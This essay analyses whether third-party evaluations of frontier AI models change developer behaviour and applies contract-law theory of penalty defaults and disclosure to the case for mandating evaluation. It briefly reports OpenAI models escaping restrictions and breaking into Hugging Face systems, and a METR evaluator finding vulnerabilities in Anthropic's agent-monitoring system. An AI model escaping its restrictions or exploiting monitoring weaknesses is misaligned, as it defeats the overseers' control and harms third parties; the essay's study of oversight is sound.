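The largest study of this question is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper, Singh and colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

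Most of these findings did not call for a response, so the team kept only the 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the team's predefined criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, the team looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86%. It found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding government action in only one case.

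The 86% measures missing public evidence of a response, which is not the same as inaction. A company that fixed a flaw without crediting the evaluator counts as not having responded, though it may have had good reason to stay quiet, since describing a repaired safeguard can help attackers. Findings that a developer addressed before release may also have left no public record. But a documented fix may not work, and the sample excludes findings that evaluators were never allowed to publish.

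The figure also includes tests that developers didn't invite, such as those by academics who study a model once it is on sale. The developer may learn of those results when everyone else does. Companies might respond better to evaluators they chose and briefed themselves, or they might respond worse if private results are easier to ignore. The published totals don't separate invited tests from uninvited ones, but they show that someone relying on public documents could confirm a proportionate response to only 25 of 179 serious findings.

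### From testing models to working inside companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). During 2026, several developers came to favour embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to employees'.

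In the first trial, one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In late May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) still presented outside evaluation mainly as a source of additional evidence about models and their safeguards.

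In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate on site for six days. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

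In September the heads of five companies spoke in favour of outside evaluators, but they did not all promise the same thing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September by pledging employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe the statements of Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft only as general support. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Musk also wanted rival companies, including Chinese ones, to test each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry standards body in July. OpenAI went beyond voluntary measures and backed the FRONTIER Act.

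Evaluators welcomed the statements and tried to make them more specific. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked for the same access that a company's own senior risk assessors have. They also wanted several evaluators at each company, with editorial control and protection from retaliation. They would allow redactions only for a few specified reasons and for a limited time. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour, and that companies should also have a duty to fix deficiencies.

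Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The METR team has six members, and Anthropic has no veto over what it publishes, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Redactions are still possible, as METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed.

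OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, describes its role in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. Their access is "scoped", meaning that OpenAI has limited it, but Apollo Research is allowed to disclose the limits. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

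Voluntary action can be fast. Both companies had contracted outsiders within about ten weeks of their promises, while the Illinois audit, which is narrower, will not begin until 2028. But if Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI also narrowed its promise within those ten weeks and faced only criticism for it.

### Does voluntary evaluation work, or do the safest volunteer?

This record is good evidence that voluntary external testing happens, at least among the leading developers, and that it uncovers problems. These developers invited outsiders to test for some of the most serious risks, METR found weaknesses at Anthropic, and evaluators gained deeper access in 2026. There is much weaker evidence that these discoveries change what developers do, because the Belfer Center's team rarely found a documented response.

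Sceptics may say that companies volunteer for outside testing when they have little to hide, but this is probably wrong if it means that the volunteers have the least dangerous capabilities. OpenAI itself placed GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for cyber capability, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The institute's grades, which measure a company's safety practices rather than how dangerous its models are, seem to fit the sceptics' view better. The four companies that named testers received the four highest overall grades, from C+ down to D+, and the other five received a D- or an F. However, outside testing is one of the 37 indicators behind the grades, so the match is partly built in.

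Other differences between the companies could explain who volunteers. A large developer can spare staff to support evaluators, and American companies have easier access to the American and British institutes than Chinese ones do. Some of the developers that named no testers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so outsiders can test them after release without asking.

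The sceptic's case is stronger for choices within a company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a critic with experience at the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and denies that evaluation organisations are independent at all. Even if they are independent, a developer could invite them to test for cyberattacks, where it expected a good result, and leave biology to its own staff, and the public record would look much as it does now.

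Evaluators could learn more by running the same tests on models whose developers did not volunteer. They could do this after release, or the Commission could order it under Article 92. If those models proved less safe than volunteers' models of similar capability, that would support the sceptic's point about differences between companies. Similar results would suggest that whether developers volunteer depends on money or habit.

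To detect selection within a company, outsiders would need to know about the tests that did not happen. Evaluators could publish how many requests each developer refused and how many projects it ended early, if their confidentiality agreements allowed it. An auditor with access to internal documents could also compare the dates of outside tests with the developer's own results. If Larkfield had commissioned an outside biology test for each of its earlier models but not for the one that came close to the threshold, that would be strong evidence of selection, unless the evaluator had been too busy to run it.

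Checking the optimist's claim requires a different kind of record. Before each outside test, the developer would write down the model's planned release date and safeguards, and afterwards note what it had changed and why. An auditor could check these notes in confidence, and the developer could publish how often its plans had changed without revealing how any attack worked.

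## How does contract theory choose between a mandate and a default?

A developer that volunteers for outside testing can later stop, or leave out a test it fears. A government could respond by making testing mandatory, or by setting a default, which lets developers keep the choice but changes what happens to those that do nothing. Lawmakers face the same decision whenever they write a rule for sales or loans, and much of the theory about it goes back to *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, a 1989 article by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner.

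Before then, few scholars studied this choice in its own right. Ayres (2003), in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, recalls that law professors did not teach which rules the parties could replace. Most scholars looked for the best rule without asking whether it would be a default or a mandate, although the best rule can depend on which it is. A rule that suits most people but badly hurts a few may be a bad mandate but a good default, because those few can opt out.

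### Reasons to leave no choice

Ayres and Gertner accept a mandate for two reasons. Either a party to the contract, such as a child, can't protect its own interests, or the contract would harm people outside it, as when a factory pays a haulier to tip waste into a river. Scholars disagree about how broadly each reason applies, but Ayres reports basic agreement that only these two can justify a mandate.

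Harm to outsiders can be indirect. Ayres describes the legal scholar Eric Posner's argument for capping interest rates. If poor borrowers who can't repay end up on public assistance, taxpayers bear part of the cost of a bad loan. A cap that discourages such loans could then be worthwhile even though lender and borrower both want them. Likewise, the seller and customer of a dangerous AI model are both willing, but other people may be harmed if things go wrong.

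A mandate can also end a wasteful contest. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Hermalin, which Ayres summarises, a reliable supplier offers to pay heavy damages if it fails, to show buyers that it doesn't expect to. Unreliable suppliers copy the offer, so the reliable one promises still more, until the promised damages far exceed any likely loss. A legal cap on damages stops the escalation, but buyers can then no longer tell suppliers apart by their offers. Ayres therefore describes mandatory rules as "information-dampening".

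### Why contracts have gaps

If neither reason applies, the parties may agree on what they like, and the law only has to deal with what they left out. The law can't avoid having some default. Schwartz and Scott (2016) point out in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* that even a court that dismisses a case because the contract is incomplete has decided who wins.

The usual advice to lawmakers is to supply the term that most parties would have wanted, so that most of them don't have to write it themselves. This can be hard to apply because some parties may care much more than others. In one of Schwartz and Scott's examples, two-thirds of an industry prefer a rule worth 100 to each pair of firms, and the rest prefer a rule worth 220. If there were 300 pairs, and neither group gained anything from the other's rule, the majority's rule would be worth 20,000 in total and the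 minority's 22,000. Lawmakers who wanted the greatest total benefit would choose the minority's rule.

Ayres and Gertner's main contribution was to ask why parties leave gaps in their contracts. Often it isn't worth paying a lawyer to write a clause about an unlikely event. In those cases, a default that most parties would have chosen works well, because the parties left the gap only to save the fee.

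But a party may also stay silent because it knows something the other side doesn't, and raising the subject would give it away. The informed party leaves out a clause that might be easy to write because it gains more from the other side's ignorance than it would from a contract that suits both. A default that favors this party rewards its silence, whereas a penalty default gives it a reason to speak up and propose something else. Lawmakers can have good reason to adopt a penalty default even if nobody wants the term itself, because they expect people to replace it.

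Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, an encyclopedia entry on theories of the subject, divides defaults along these lines, into "market-mimicking" and "information-forcing" rules.

### A sale with no quantity

If a buyer and a seller sign a contract for wheat but forget to state the price, an American court will normally supply a reasonable one. If they forget the quantity, the court will normally refuse to enforce the contract, which amounts to a default quantity of zero. Hardly anyone who signs a contract to buy wheat wants no wheat, so the quantity rule can't be a guess at what most parties would have chosen.

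A court can fill a missing price more easily than a missing quantity. It can look up the market price of wheat, but to find the right quantity it must study the needs of this particular buyer and seller, who could have written the number down in a moment. The zero default makes them do so, which spares the court, partly funded by taxpayers, an expensive inquiry later. The default serves to inform the court, since neither party is hiding anything from the other, and it penalizes both because either could have supplied the quantity.

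### The mill and the carrier

*Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, shows how the theory applies when one party knows more than the other. The crankshaft of a flour mill broke, and the owners sent it by carrier to be used as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, which kept the mill idle for several extra days. The owners sued for their lost profits and failed. The court limited damages to losses that arise in "the usual course of things" or that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. A carrier would not ordinarily expect a mill to stop without one shaft, since the owners might have had a spare.

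Some invented figures show why this rule might lead the mill's owners to tell the carrier how much a delay would cost them. Suppose that one delivery in ten arrives late, and that the carrier can halve this risk by spending £20 on extra care. Nineteen customers in twenty would lose £100 from a delay, and the twentieth is a mill that would lose £1,000. Extra care saves the mill £50 on average but an ordinary customer only £5, so it is worth £20 only for the mill. Carriers compete and charge what a delivery costs them.

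If carriers had to pay every customer's full loss, the average claim would be £145. A carrier that couldn't tell its customers apart would take no extra care and would add £14.50 to every fare. The mill would be fully covered for that £14.50. If it disclosed how much it could lose, the carrier would take extra care and charge the mill £70: £20 for the care and £50 for the remaining risk. The mill would therefore keep quiet, and the carrier would not take precautions that are worth more than they cost.

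Under the *Hadley* rule, if a mill tells the carrier nothing, the carrier owes at most £100 and adds £10 to the fare. The mill then pays that £10 and bears £90 of uncompensated expected loss, for a total of £100. If it speaks up and pays the £70, it is fully covered and saves £30, so it will speak up unless doing so costs more than £30.

Which default is better depends on the mix of customers. If nineteen in twenty stood to lose £1,000, full liability would be the better default. A carrier would then take extra care for everyone and add nearly £68 to the fare, and the few ordinary customers could save about £58 each by telling the carrier how little they had at stake. *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract* (Bebchuk and Shavell, 1991) shows formally when limited liability is the better rule and when unlimited liability is, taking into account what buyers tell sellers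 and how much care sellers take.

A customer may also stay silent because, as Schwartz and Scott note, a carrier with little competition can raise its price for customers who reveal how much a delivery matters to them. Barry Adler argued in *Questionable Ascent* (1999) that the standard account of *Hadley* had overlooked some of the ways customers can pool, so that the carrier learns nothing from their silence. His central point, as he later put it in *Hadley Reprise*, was that this can happen even when the party with the private information also has market power. He still thought penalty defaults could be efficient, but in fewer circumstances than scholars had believed.

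### Choosing whom to penalise

Ayres and Gertner argue that whom a default should penalise depends on who needs the information. If the other party needs it, the law should penalise the party that knows more, such as the mill in *Hadley*. If a court needs it, the law can penalise both parties, as it does when a contract leaves out the quantity.

Sometimes the hidden information is the law itself. An insurance company or a car dealer signs thousands of contracts and knows the default rules, while its customers usually don't. Ayres therefore defends reading an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, which gives the experienced party a reason to be clear.

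Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, doubts that this works on insurers. She argues that the practice looks like a penalty default, but that insurers have little incentive to escape the penalty if it falls equally on their competitors and policyholders pay for it.

Ayres and Gertner also warn that a default that penalises one party can give the other a windfall. Suppose that when a contract omitted a term, the buyer could walk away from the sale but the seller could not. The seller would have a reason to point out the omission, but a buyer who noticed it would have good reason to say nothing, because it could buy elsewhere if the market price fell and insist on delivery if the price rose. Penalising both sides, or having the penalty paid to the state, avoids this problem.

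### Do penalty defaults exist, and can lawmakers design them?

Eric Posner became more critical of the theory over time. In the essay that Ayres answered in 2003, Posner accepted that courts use some penalty defaults, but said that nobody could measure the quantities that determine whether a penalty default or a majority default is better. In *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, Posner (2006) denied that there were any.

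The two standard examples could fit this view. If most customers have ordinary losses, they may not want to pay for cover that only mills need, so the *Hadley* rule could be what the majority would choose. A missing quantity could also mean that the parties never finished their agreement, leaving nothing to enforce.

Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, replied that penalty defaults do exist and should. On Schwartz and Scott's account, he counts any default that leads parties to reveal information they would otherwise have withheld. His first example is a Wisconsin statute that sets a default interest rate for consumer loans, so that a lender who wants to charge more has to say so. Schwartz and Scott object that people reveal something whenever they replace a default. They would reserve the term for rules that lead parties to reveal information that helps them perform the contract better.

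Much of this dispute is about definitions. Schwartz and Scott themselves use the term "information-forcing rule" for the refusal to enforce a contract that lacks an essential term, such as quantity. Their test of whether anyone can do something better with the information is what matters for policy. In *Hadley*, the carrier can use the information to take more care. A disclosure that changed only the wording of the contract would be worth little.

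Their more serious objection is that lawmakers lack the information to set good penalty defaults. For shipping, lawmakers would need to know how much different customers value punctual delivery, how many customers there are of each kind, what precautions cost, and what it costs to negotiate a different term. They would also have to predict how the informed party would respond to each possible rule. The answers would differ for railways, lorries and aircraft, and would change over time. The lawyers and professors who draft America's model contract rules hold no hearings and commission no studies, so Schwartz and Scott conclude that these drafters could not create efficient penalty defaults.

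A penalty default may not be necessary. Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, asks whether there is any theoretical case for one, and Schwartz and Scott credit him with an alternative for the shipping example. The carrier promises to cover every customer's full loss but gives a small discount to those who say in advance how much they could lose. Customers are covered either way, so they all take the discount, and the carrier learns their potential losses without a penalty. Schwartz and Scott add that this might not work if making a credible statement of one's losses were expensive.

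Ayres had conceded much of the measurement problem in 2003 but drew a different conclusion. He thought that the choice between two defaults is often close, but that lawmakers can still recognise the cases where one party's private knowledge does the most damage. This seems right when a contract omits the quantity, because it is clear without any measurement that the parties know what quantity they intended and the court doesn't. Judging the *Hadley* rule takes more facts, since a change in the mix of customers can make the opposite rule better.

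### Harm to outsiders and the case for a mandate

Contract theory favours mandatory evaluation of frontier models from the start. Ayres and Gertner justify mandatory rules as protecting either the parties to a contract or people outside it. Developers are large companies with good lawyers and don't need protection from their own decisions, but their models may harm people who have no dealings with them, so the second reason applies. Schwartz and Scott's preference for defaults that are easy to opt out of does not apply here, because they limit it to contracts that don't harm third parties and leave harms such as pollution to other laws.

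A default also depends on the right parties opting out. In a contract between two companies, those that replace the default are mostly those it suits badly. But a developer might opt out of external evaluation either because its model is plainly harmless and evaluation would delay it needlessly, or because it fears what the evaluator would find.

Suppose ten developers each have a model ready for release, and an outside evaluation would cost each of them $2 million, mostly in delay. Eight of the models are safe. For each of the other two, the evaluation would lead to a repair that prevents $50 million of harm to the public. A mandate would cost $20 million and prevent $100 million of harm, a net gain of $80 million. Under an ideal default, only the eight safe developers would opt out, and the net gain would be $96 million. If one of the risky developers also opted out, the net gain would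 fall to $48 million. Assuming all the safe developers opt out, the mandate does better on average if each risky developer has more than a one-in-six chance of opting out.

In the same example, a mandate that costs $20 million is worthwhile only if developers repair at least a fifth of the harm that evaluators discover. The Belfer Center's team could document a proportionate response to only 14% of serious findings, although the true rate may be much higher, and real costs and harms could be very different from those in the example. Harm to outsiders justifies making developers reduce that harm, but it justifies compulsory testing only if somebody acts on the results. A government that requires tests should therefore also decide who must respond to a bad result.

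Harm to outsiders does not rule out every kind of default either. Ayres lists it among the factors lawmakers should weigh when deciding how hard a default should be to leave, which assumes that they can sometimes keep a default despite the harm. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) applies the idea of a penalty default to pollution and other harms to the public, with five examples from American environmental law.

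A contract with a missing quantity is a closer parallel to AI than *Hadley* is. In *Hadley*, the information goes to a carrier that can change its price and its precautions. People who might catch an engineered disease have no contract with the developer and can't change its terms, so telling them about the danger achieves little unless a regulator, a court or a customer can act for them. When a contract leaves out the quantity, the information goes to a public body, which withholds its help until the parties supply what they can easily provide. A law that bars release until the developer files its test results works in much the same way.

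The penalty would have to fall on the developer, which knows most about the model. If the penalty were a presumption of carelessness in court, people harmed by the model would receive a windfall. This should cause little trouble, because they can't arrange to be harmed or induce the developer to skip its evaluation. Evaluators might also profit, because they could charge a great deal if few were available and hiring one were the only way to escape a heavy penalty.

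Boardman's doubt about insurers applies only in part. A fixed fee on every untested model would fall equally on all developers, who might pass it on to their customers. A legal burden that costs more for a dangerous model than for a safe one would affect competitors differently, so they could not all treat it as a normal cost of business.

Schwartz and Scott's objection about knowledge is weaker for AI in some respects. The drafters they discuss write rules for the whole American economy, and Schwartz and Scott accept that narrower rules have more predictable effects. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models. An AI regulator can also hold hearings, demand documents and hire experts. But the models change within months, so a well-chosen penalty could soon be too light or too heavy. The details of a mandate can also become outdated, and developers can't opt out of them.

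### Which details could be defaults?

A government could therefore require external evaluation and use defaults for its details. Schwartz and Scott distinguish rules that work almost everywhere from rules whose best content depends on the trade. The deadline for complaints, for example, should be shorter for goods that spoil than for machines. A requirement that an independent body test the model before release is the first kind of rule. How long a test should last and which tasks it should include depend on the model, so lawmakers are more likely to get these wrong.

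A law could give the evaluator 20 business days, the figure in the European Code, unless it agrees to another period. The evaluator might accept five days for a small update to a model it already knows, or ask for forty for a new flagship that can work on its own for long periods. The default would save the parties from negotiating when 20 days suited them both. Requiring the evaluator's consent would also partly make up for the absence of the people at risk from the negotiation, although an evaluator that wanted the developer's next contract might agree too easily. The law could require the regulator's approval for any shorter period and let the parties extend it freely.

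The testing method could also be a default. An evaluator might use a published set of biology tests unless it could explain why other tests would reveal more. If the published set were mandatory, developers would keep training against the same questions, and evaluators would have to keep using them after they had stopped being informative.

A developer could be free to have the evaluation start during training, but not to postpone it until a month after release. Starting during training may lose the developer less time and leaves nobody outside worse off, whereas postponing saves time by exposing the public to an untested model. Similarly, adding a risk to the evaluation is harmless, but a developer that could drop biology could avoid the very test the public needs. The evaluator's right to report a bad result should also be fixed, because a developer that could bargain it away could comply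 with the mandate and still keep the result secret.

The choice between a mandate and a default is harder when models differ more in risk. If a regulator can easily tell that a model is harmless, it can exempt that model, as the European Code does for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. If only the developer knows how risky its model is, a penalty default might lead developers of safe and risky models to act differently and so reveal which models are risky.

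A penalty default can't reveal what the developer doesn't know. The mill's owners in *Hadley* knew they had no spare shaft, but Larkfield's staff disagree about whether their biology tests were too easy. A burden on untested models might at most bring that disagreement into the open. Someone would have to run a harder test to find out who is right.

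## When would a penalty make a developer reveal what it knows?

A penalty on untested models can separate safe developers from risky ones because a developer that expects a bad result also expects to lose more by being evaluated. The right size for the penalty depends on how much more, which in turn depends on how good the evaluators are.

### Two developers and one penalty

Suppose only the developer knows whether its model is safe or risky. An outside evaluation costs the developer c, mostly in delay. If the evaluator finds a danger, the developer pays a further r to fix the model and release it late. A developer that goes without evaluation incurs a penalty P. The evaluator catches a risky model with probability q and never fails a safe one. All the figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

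A safe developer expects to pay c for evaluation, so it hires an evaluator if c is less than the penalty P. A risky developer expects to pay c + qr, so it hires one only if that sum is less than P. If P is between c and c + qr, only the safe developer hires an evaluator, so the penalty separates the two. For example, if c is 5, r is 60 and the evaluator catches every risky model (q = 1), evaluation costs a safe developer 5 and a risky one 65, so any penalty between 5 and 65 separates them.

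| Penalty | Safe developer | Risky developer | What an untested model tells an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pays the penalty | Pays the penalty | Nothing, since no model is tested |
| 30 | Has its model evaluated | Pays the penalty | The model is risky |
| 100 | Has its model evaluated | Has its model evaluated | There are no untested models, as under a mandate |

Now suppose the evaluator catches only 30% of risky models. The risky developer's expected cost falls from 65 to 23 (5 plus 30% of 60), which is below the penalty of 30, so it chooses evaluation and passes 70% of the time. If 20 developers in 100 are risky, all 80 safe ones pass, along with 14 of the risky ones. About 15% of the models that pass are then risky, compared with 20% before testing. Evaluation is still useful because it catches six risky models. But since safe and risky developers both choose it, an observer learns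 nothing from that choice, and learns little from a pass.

With such a weak test, a penalty of 15 would sort developers better, since it lies between 5 and 23. A government that doubts its evaluators might therefore want a penalty only a little higher than the cost of evaluation to a safe developer. But this cost varies. If a quarter of the safe developers were about to launch a product and would lose 20 from the delay, they would pay the penalty of 15 as well. There would then be 20 safe and 20 risky developers without an evaluation, and an observer could only guess which were which. The government would have to raise the penalty above 20 to get the hurried developers evaluated, and at 23 the risky ones would start to choose evaluation too.

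Evaluators may also fail safe models by mistake. If they failed one safe model in ten, a safe developer would expect to pay 11, and the range of useful penalties would shrink to between 11 and 23. In general, the width of the range is r times the difference between the evaluator's chance of failing a risky model and its chance of failing a safe one. If the two chances are equal, no penalty will separate safe developers from risky ones.

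Even a penalty that separates developers perfectly leaves evaluators testing only safe models, while every risky model goes on sale without an outside test. The separation prevents harm only if somebody acts on the information it provides. For example, customers could avoid untested models, or the European Commission could use its power to evaluate them itself.

If the Commission always followed up with a perfect test, going without evaluation would cost a risky developer the penalty of 30 and then another 65, so it would do better to volunteer. If the Commission checked only one untested model in four, the expected cost would be about 46, and the developer would prefer to go without evaluation. It would volunteer once the chance of a check passed about 54%. Above that level, the penalty default would work like a mandate, although the Commission would rarely have to test a model.

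### Could customers supply the penalty themselves?

The penalty can come from customers as well as the law. If customers assumed the worst about any model without an outside test, its developer would lose sales, and that loss would be part of P. Economists explained in the early 1980s why this pressure might be strong enough to make every seller disclose everything.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may legally stay silent but may not lie. If the label gives no number, a sensible customer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", the customer assumes exactly six. The seller can't profit from vagueness,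 so even a seller with few apples and no competitors states the true number.

Suppose the expected harm to customers from five AI models is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and customers reduce what they will pay by the harm they expect. If every developer stays silent, customers assume the average of 30, so the developers at 10 and 20 gain by publishing their results. Customers then know that the remaining models average 40, so the developer at 30 publishes too. That leaves an average of 45, so the developer at 40 publishes. If the last developer stays silent, customers can still infer that its model's expected harm is 50. Economists call this process unravelling.

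Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for what he calls games of persuasion. An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, holds several pieces of evidence and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the customer or regulator can detect that something is missing, their best response is extreme scepticism, and the interested party then discloses everything.

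If unravelling worked for frontier models, a government would hardly need a penalty, because it would only have to punish lies. But five of the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index named no outside testers for their flagship models, and they were still in business. Some may have had nothing bad to hide, while others may have judged that silence would do them little harm.

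Part of the explanation is that dangerous capabilities are harder to verify than a count of apples. Grossman limits the argument to statements that someone can check afterwards at negligible cost, and contrasts them with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A developer's claim that "our model can't help an amateur make a pathogen" is closer to the doctor's. An external evaluator can make it more credible, but only by doing expensive work that the simple argument leaves out.

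Milgrom's condition that the audience can detect missing evidence is also hard to meet. A developer may run hundreds of tests and publish only the twenty that went well, because readers won't notice the absence of a test they have never heard of, as they would a number missing from a label. A long and entirely truthful system card can therefore still mislead them.

Customers would also punish developers mainly for risks that the customers themselves face. A company that buys access to a coding model may care a great deal about whether the model leaks the company's files, but very little about whether someone else could use the model to plan an epidemic.

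### Why silence may be innocent

Unravelling also requires customers to know that the seller has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One answer in later literature is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad forecast can pass for one without a forecast.

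This changes the example with five models. Suppose there are also five developers that have never tested for the danger, and their models have an average expected harm of 30. The developers at 10 and 20 publish as before, and the silent group now averages about 34. The developer at 30 then publishes too, which leaves the average just over 34. The developers at 40 and 50 stay silent because publishing would only hurt them. Customers can't tell them from the untested developers and expect a harm of about 34 from any silent developer's model.

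In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) describe how developers with bad news benefit from being mistaken for those that know nothing. This hurts the ignorant developers, since customers think their models are slightly worse than they are. The ignorant developers would like to prove that they haven't looked, but this is hard to do. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor could not confirm it, whereas a state can compel testimony under oath and demand documents.

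Frontier developers may lack an external evaluation for many other innocent reasons. The evaluator may have been busy, as METR was with GPT-5.5. The developer may be small, or in a hurry. These possibilities make it hard for outsiders to tell when a developer is avoiding a bad result. A law that required developers to explain why they had no evaluation, with evidence such as their correspondence with evaluators, would make it somewhat easier.

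The argument also assumes that people draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in an experiment with a simple game, in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver then had to act. They also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and receivers what they thought a sender's silence meant. The answers helped show whether senders who stayed silent were making a mistake themselves or taking advantage of receivers' mistakes.

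Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers, however, were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. According to Jin and colleagues, senders kept quiet because they correctly expected receivers to be too trusting.

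A laboratory game differs greatly from the sale of an AI model to a bank, and professional buyers may be warier than the participants were. But the condition about feedback is harder to meet for catastrophic risks. Buyers of used cars soon find out what the seller didn't mention, whereas people who use an untested AI model will usually see nothing go wrong, even if the model is unsafe and they have just been lucky. They therefore have few chances to learn to treat a developer's silence as a warning. A regulator could provide some of the missing feedback by evaluating a random sample of untested models and publishing the results.

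Even well-informed developers can hide what they know from customers like these. In the version with five models and no ignorant developers, suppose customers keep assuming a harm of 30 from any silent developer, however many others publish. The developers whose models have harms of 40 and 50 are then better off staying silent, and the one whose model has a harm of 30 gains nothing by publishing.

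### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

If developers are comfortable staying silent, a government may want to require them to disclose whatever they know. But a developer can often limit what it must disclose by choosing how much to learn.

Polinsky and Shavell analyse this choice for ordinary products. Each firm in their model starts out not knowing how harmful its product is and can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish good results and withhold bad ones, so a test can raise its profits but can't lower them, apart from what the test costs. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm loses customers after a bad result. An untested firm also does better under mandatory disclosure, because customers no longer suspect it of hiding something. For both reasons, a test is worth less to the firm when disclosure is mandatory, and fewer firms pay for one.

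To see how large the effect might be, suppose that none of the ten developers has tested its model yet. A test costs 5 for half of them and 20 for the other half. Each developer earns 100 minus the harm that customers expect from its model. The possible harms are again 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, all equally likely.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings with a test, before its cost | About 74 | 70 |
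| Earnings without a test | About 66 | 70 |
| Gain from testing | Nearly 9 | 0 |
| Who tests | The five with cheap tests | Nobody |
| Models whose harm customers learn, on average | Three of ten | None |

The example exaggerates a little. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test still has some value to the firm under the duty, because a firm that knows how customers will react can set a better price. They show that if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. A firm would then skip a $6 million test worth $10 million to society, because the test would be worth only $5 million to the firm.

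They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, since a duty to disclose makes much better use of whatever information firms have by ensuring that customers also hear the bad news. The conclusion is the same if courts hold firms liable only for negligence, because firms in the model take proper care and so never have to pay. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm it causes, customers expect full compensation, so they don't care what the firm discloses or whether disclosure is mandatory.

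An earlier paper by one of the same scholars, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), is more favorable to a duty to disclose. Shavell finds that people spend too much on information before a sale when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable, though buyers may need the freedom to stay silent. For example, a seller might pay for a survey of a house just to have good news to advertise, even if the survey would change nothing except the price.

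In both papers the duty reduces testing, but they differ on whether there was too much testing without it. In Shavell's earlier model, the seller has all the bargaining power and so captures the full value of what it learns. A firm that sells to many customers at a single price usually captures only part of that value. A frontier developer captures even less, because most of the benefit from discovering that a model could help start an epidemic goes to people who will never pay the developer. Frontier developers are therefore more likely to test too little than too much.

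In the example of the ten developers, if only a tenth of the harm fell on customers, a developer free to withhold a bad result would gain less than 1 from testing. Even the cheap test costs 5, so nobody would test under either rule. The freedom to stay silent encourages testing only when customers will pay more for a model with a good result, and they will pay little to know that a model is safe for other people.

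Shavell also assumed that, before any test, the seller knew no more than the buyer. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop that assumption. They imagine a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. A surveyor could find out. If the law requires the owner to pass on the surveyor's report, owners with strong suspicions won't hire one, because they would rather pass for owners who never had a reason to worry. Owners of sounder houses will hire one to set themselves apart, so most surveys will be of the houses least likely to have a problem.

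Larkfield is in much the same position as the suspicious homeowner, since a harder biology test would turn a vague worry into a finding. If it had to disclose findings but didn't have to run the test, its lawyers might well advise against running it.

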